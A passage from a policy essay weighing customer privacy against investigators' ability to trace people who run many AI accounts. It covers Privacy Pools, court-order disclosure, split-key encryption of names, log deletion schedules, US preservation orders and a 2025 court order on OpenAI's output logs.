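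Privacy Pools doesn't help identify a common controller, because a controller with lawfully earned money can make thirty deposits that all qualify. If the controller then withdrew the money to thirty new wallets, the first-funder rule would not reveal the wallets' common source, as with Tornado Cash. It is also unclear how Europe's coming ban on accounts that allow anonymous transactions will apply to exchanges that accept money from such a pool.

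### Court orders and deletion

Companies can instead keep identifying records but disclose them only under a court order. Investigators can still get the records, but companies can't share them informally. How much this protects customers depends on what the law requires. The subpoena in *Gratkowski* didn't need a judge's approval. The IRS did need a court's permission for its request, but it still got records on thousands of people it didn't specifically suspect. Requiring a court order also doesn't prevent someone from stealing the records or bribing an employee for them.

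Cryptography can help protect customers' names from theft. A company could encrypt each name and split the key among, say, three organisations, so that at least two must cooperate to read it. A bribed employee at one of them would then get nothing useful. But this also makes it hard to find out whether accounts share a controller. To learn whether 1,000 credentials belong to one person, a court might have to decrypt the names behind all 1,000, including those of many unrelated people. Giving credentials with the same owner the same tag would avoid this, but it would also let the provider link every customer's accounts all the time.

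Deleting logs quickly protects them from thieves, curious employees and future governments, but it also shortens the time available to trace an incident. If a provider deletes prompts after seven days and the victim takes ten days to find the intrusion, a canary in a stolen file won't help. Requests that go through another country's authorities can take months, so they would usually arrive too late.

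Investigators can partly make up for short retention by acting early. In the United States, they can order a communications or cloud company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the order once, while they apply for permission to see them. They need to know which company to ask, though. Short retention is a much bigger problem for reconstructing how a fleet grew over the previous year than for following canaries planted in an ongoing scam, because with canaries the provider only has to search the past few hours or days.

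A provider could also delete different records at different times, for example prompts after a month and billing records after several years. This would remove the most revealing text first while still letting the provider find accounts that had shared a card. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted its API customers' logs after 30 days, but that May a judge in a copyright case brought by newspapers ordered it to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. It had to do so until September. A promise to delete data therefore protects privacy less than never collecting it, and no provider can promise to delete payments from a public ledger.
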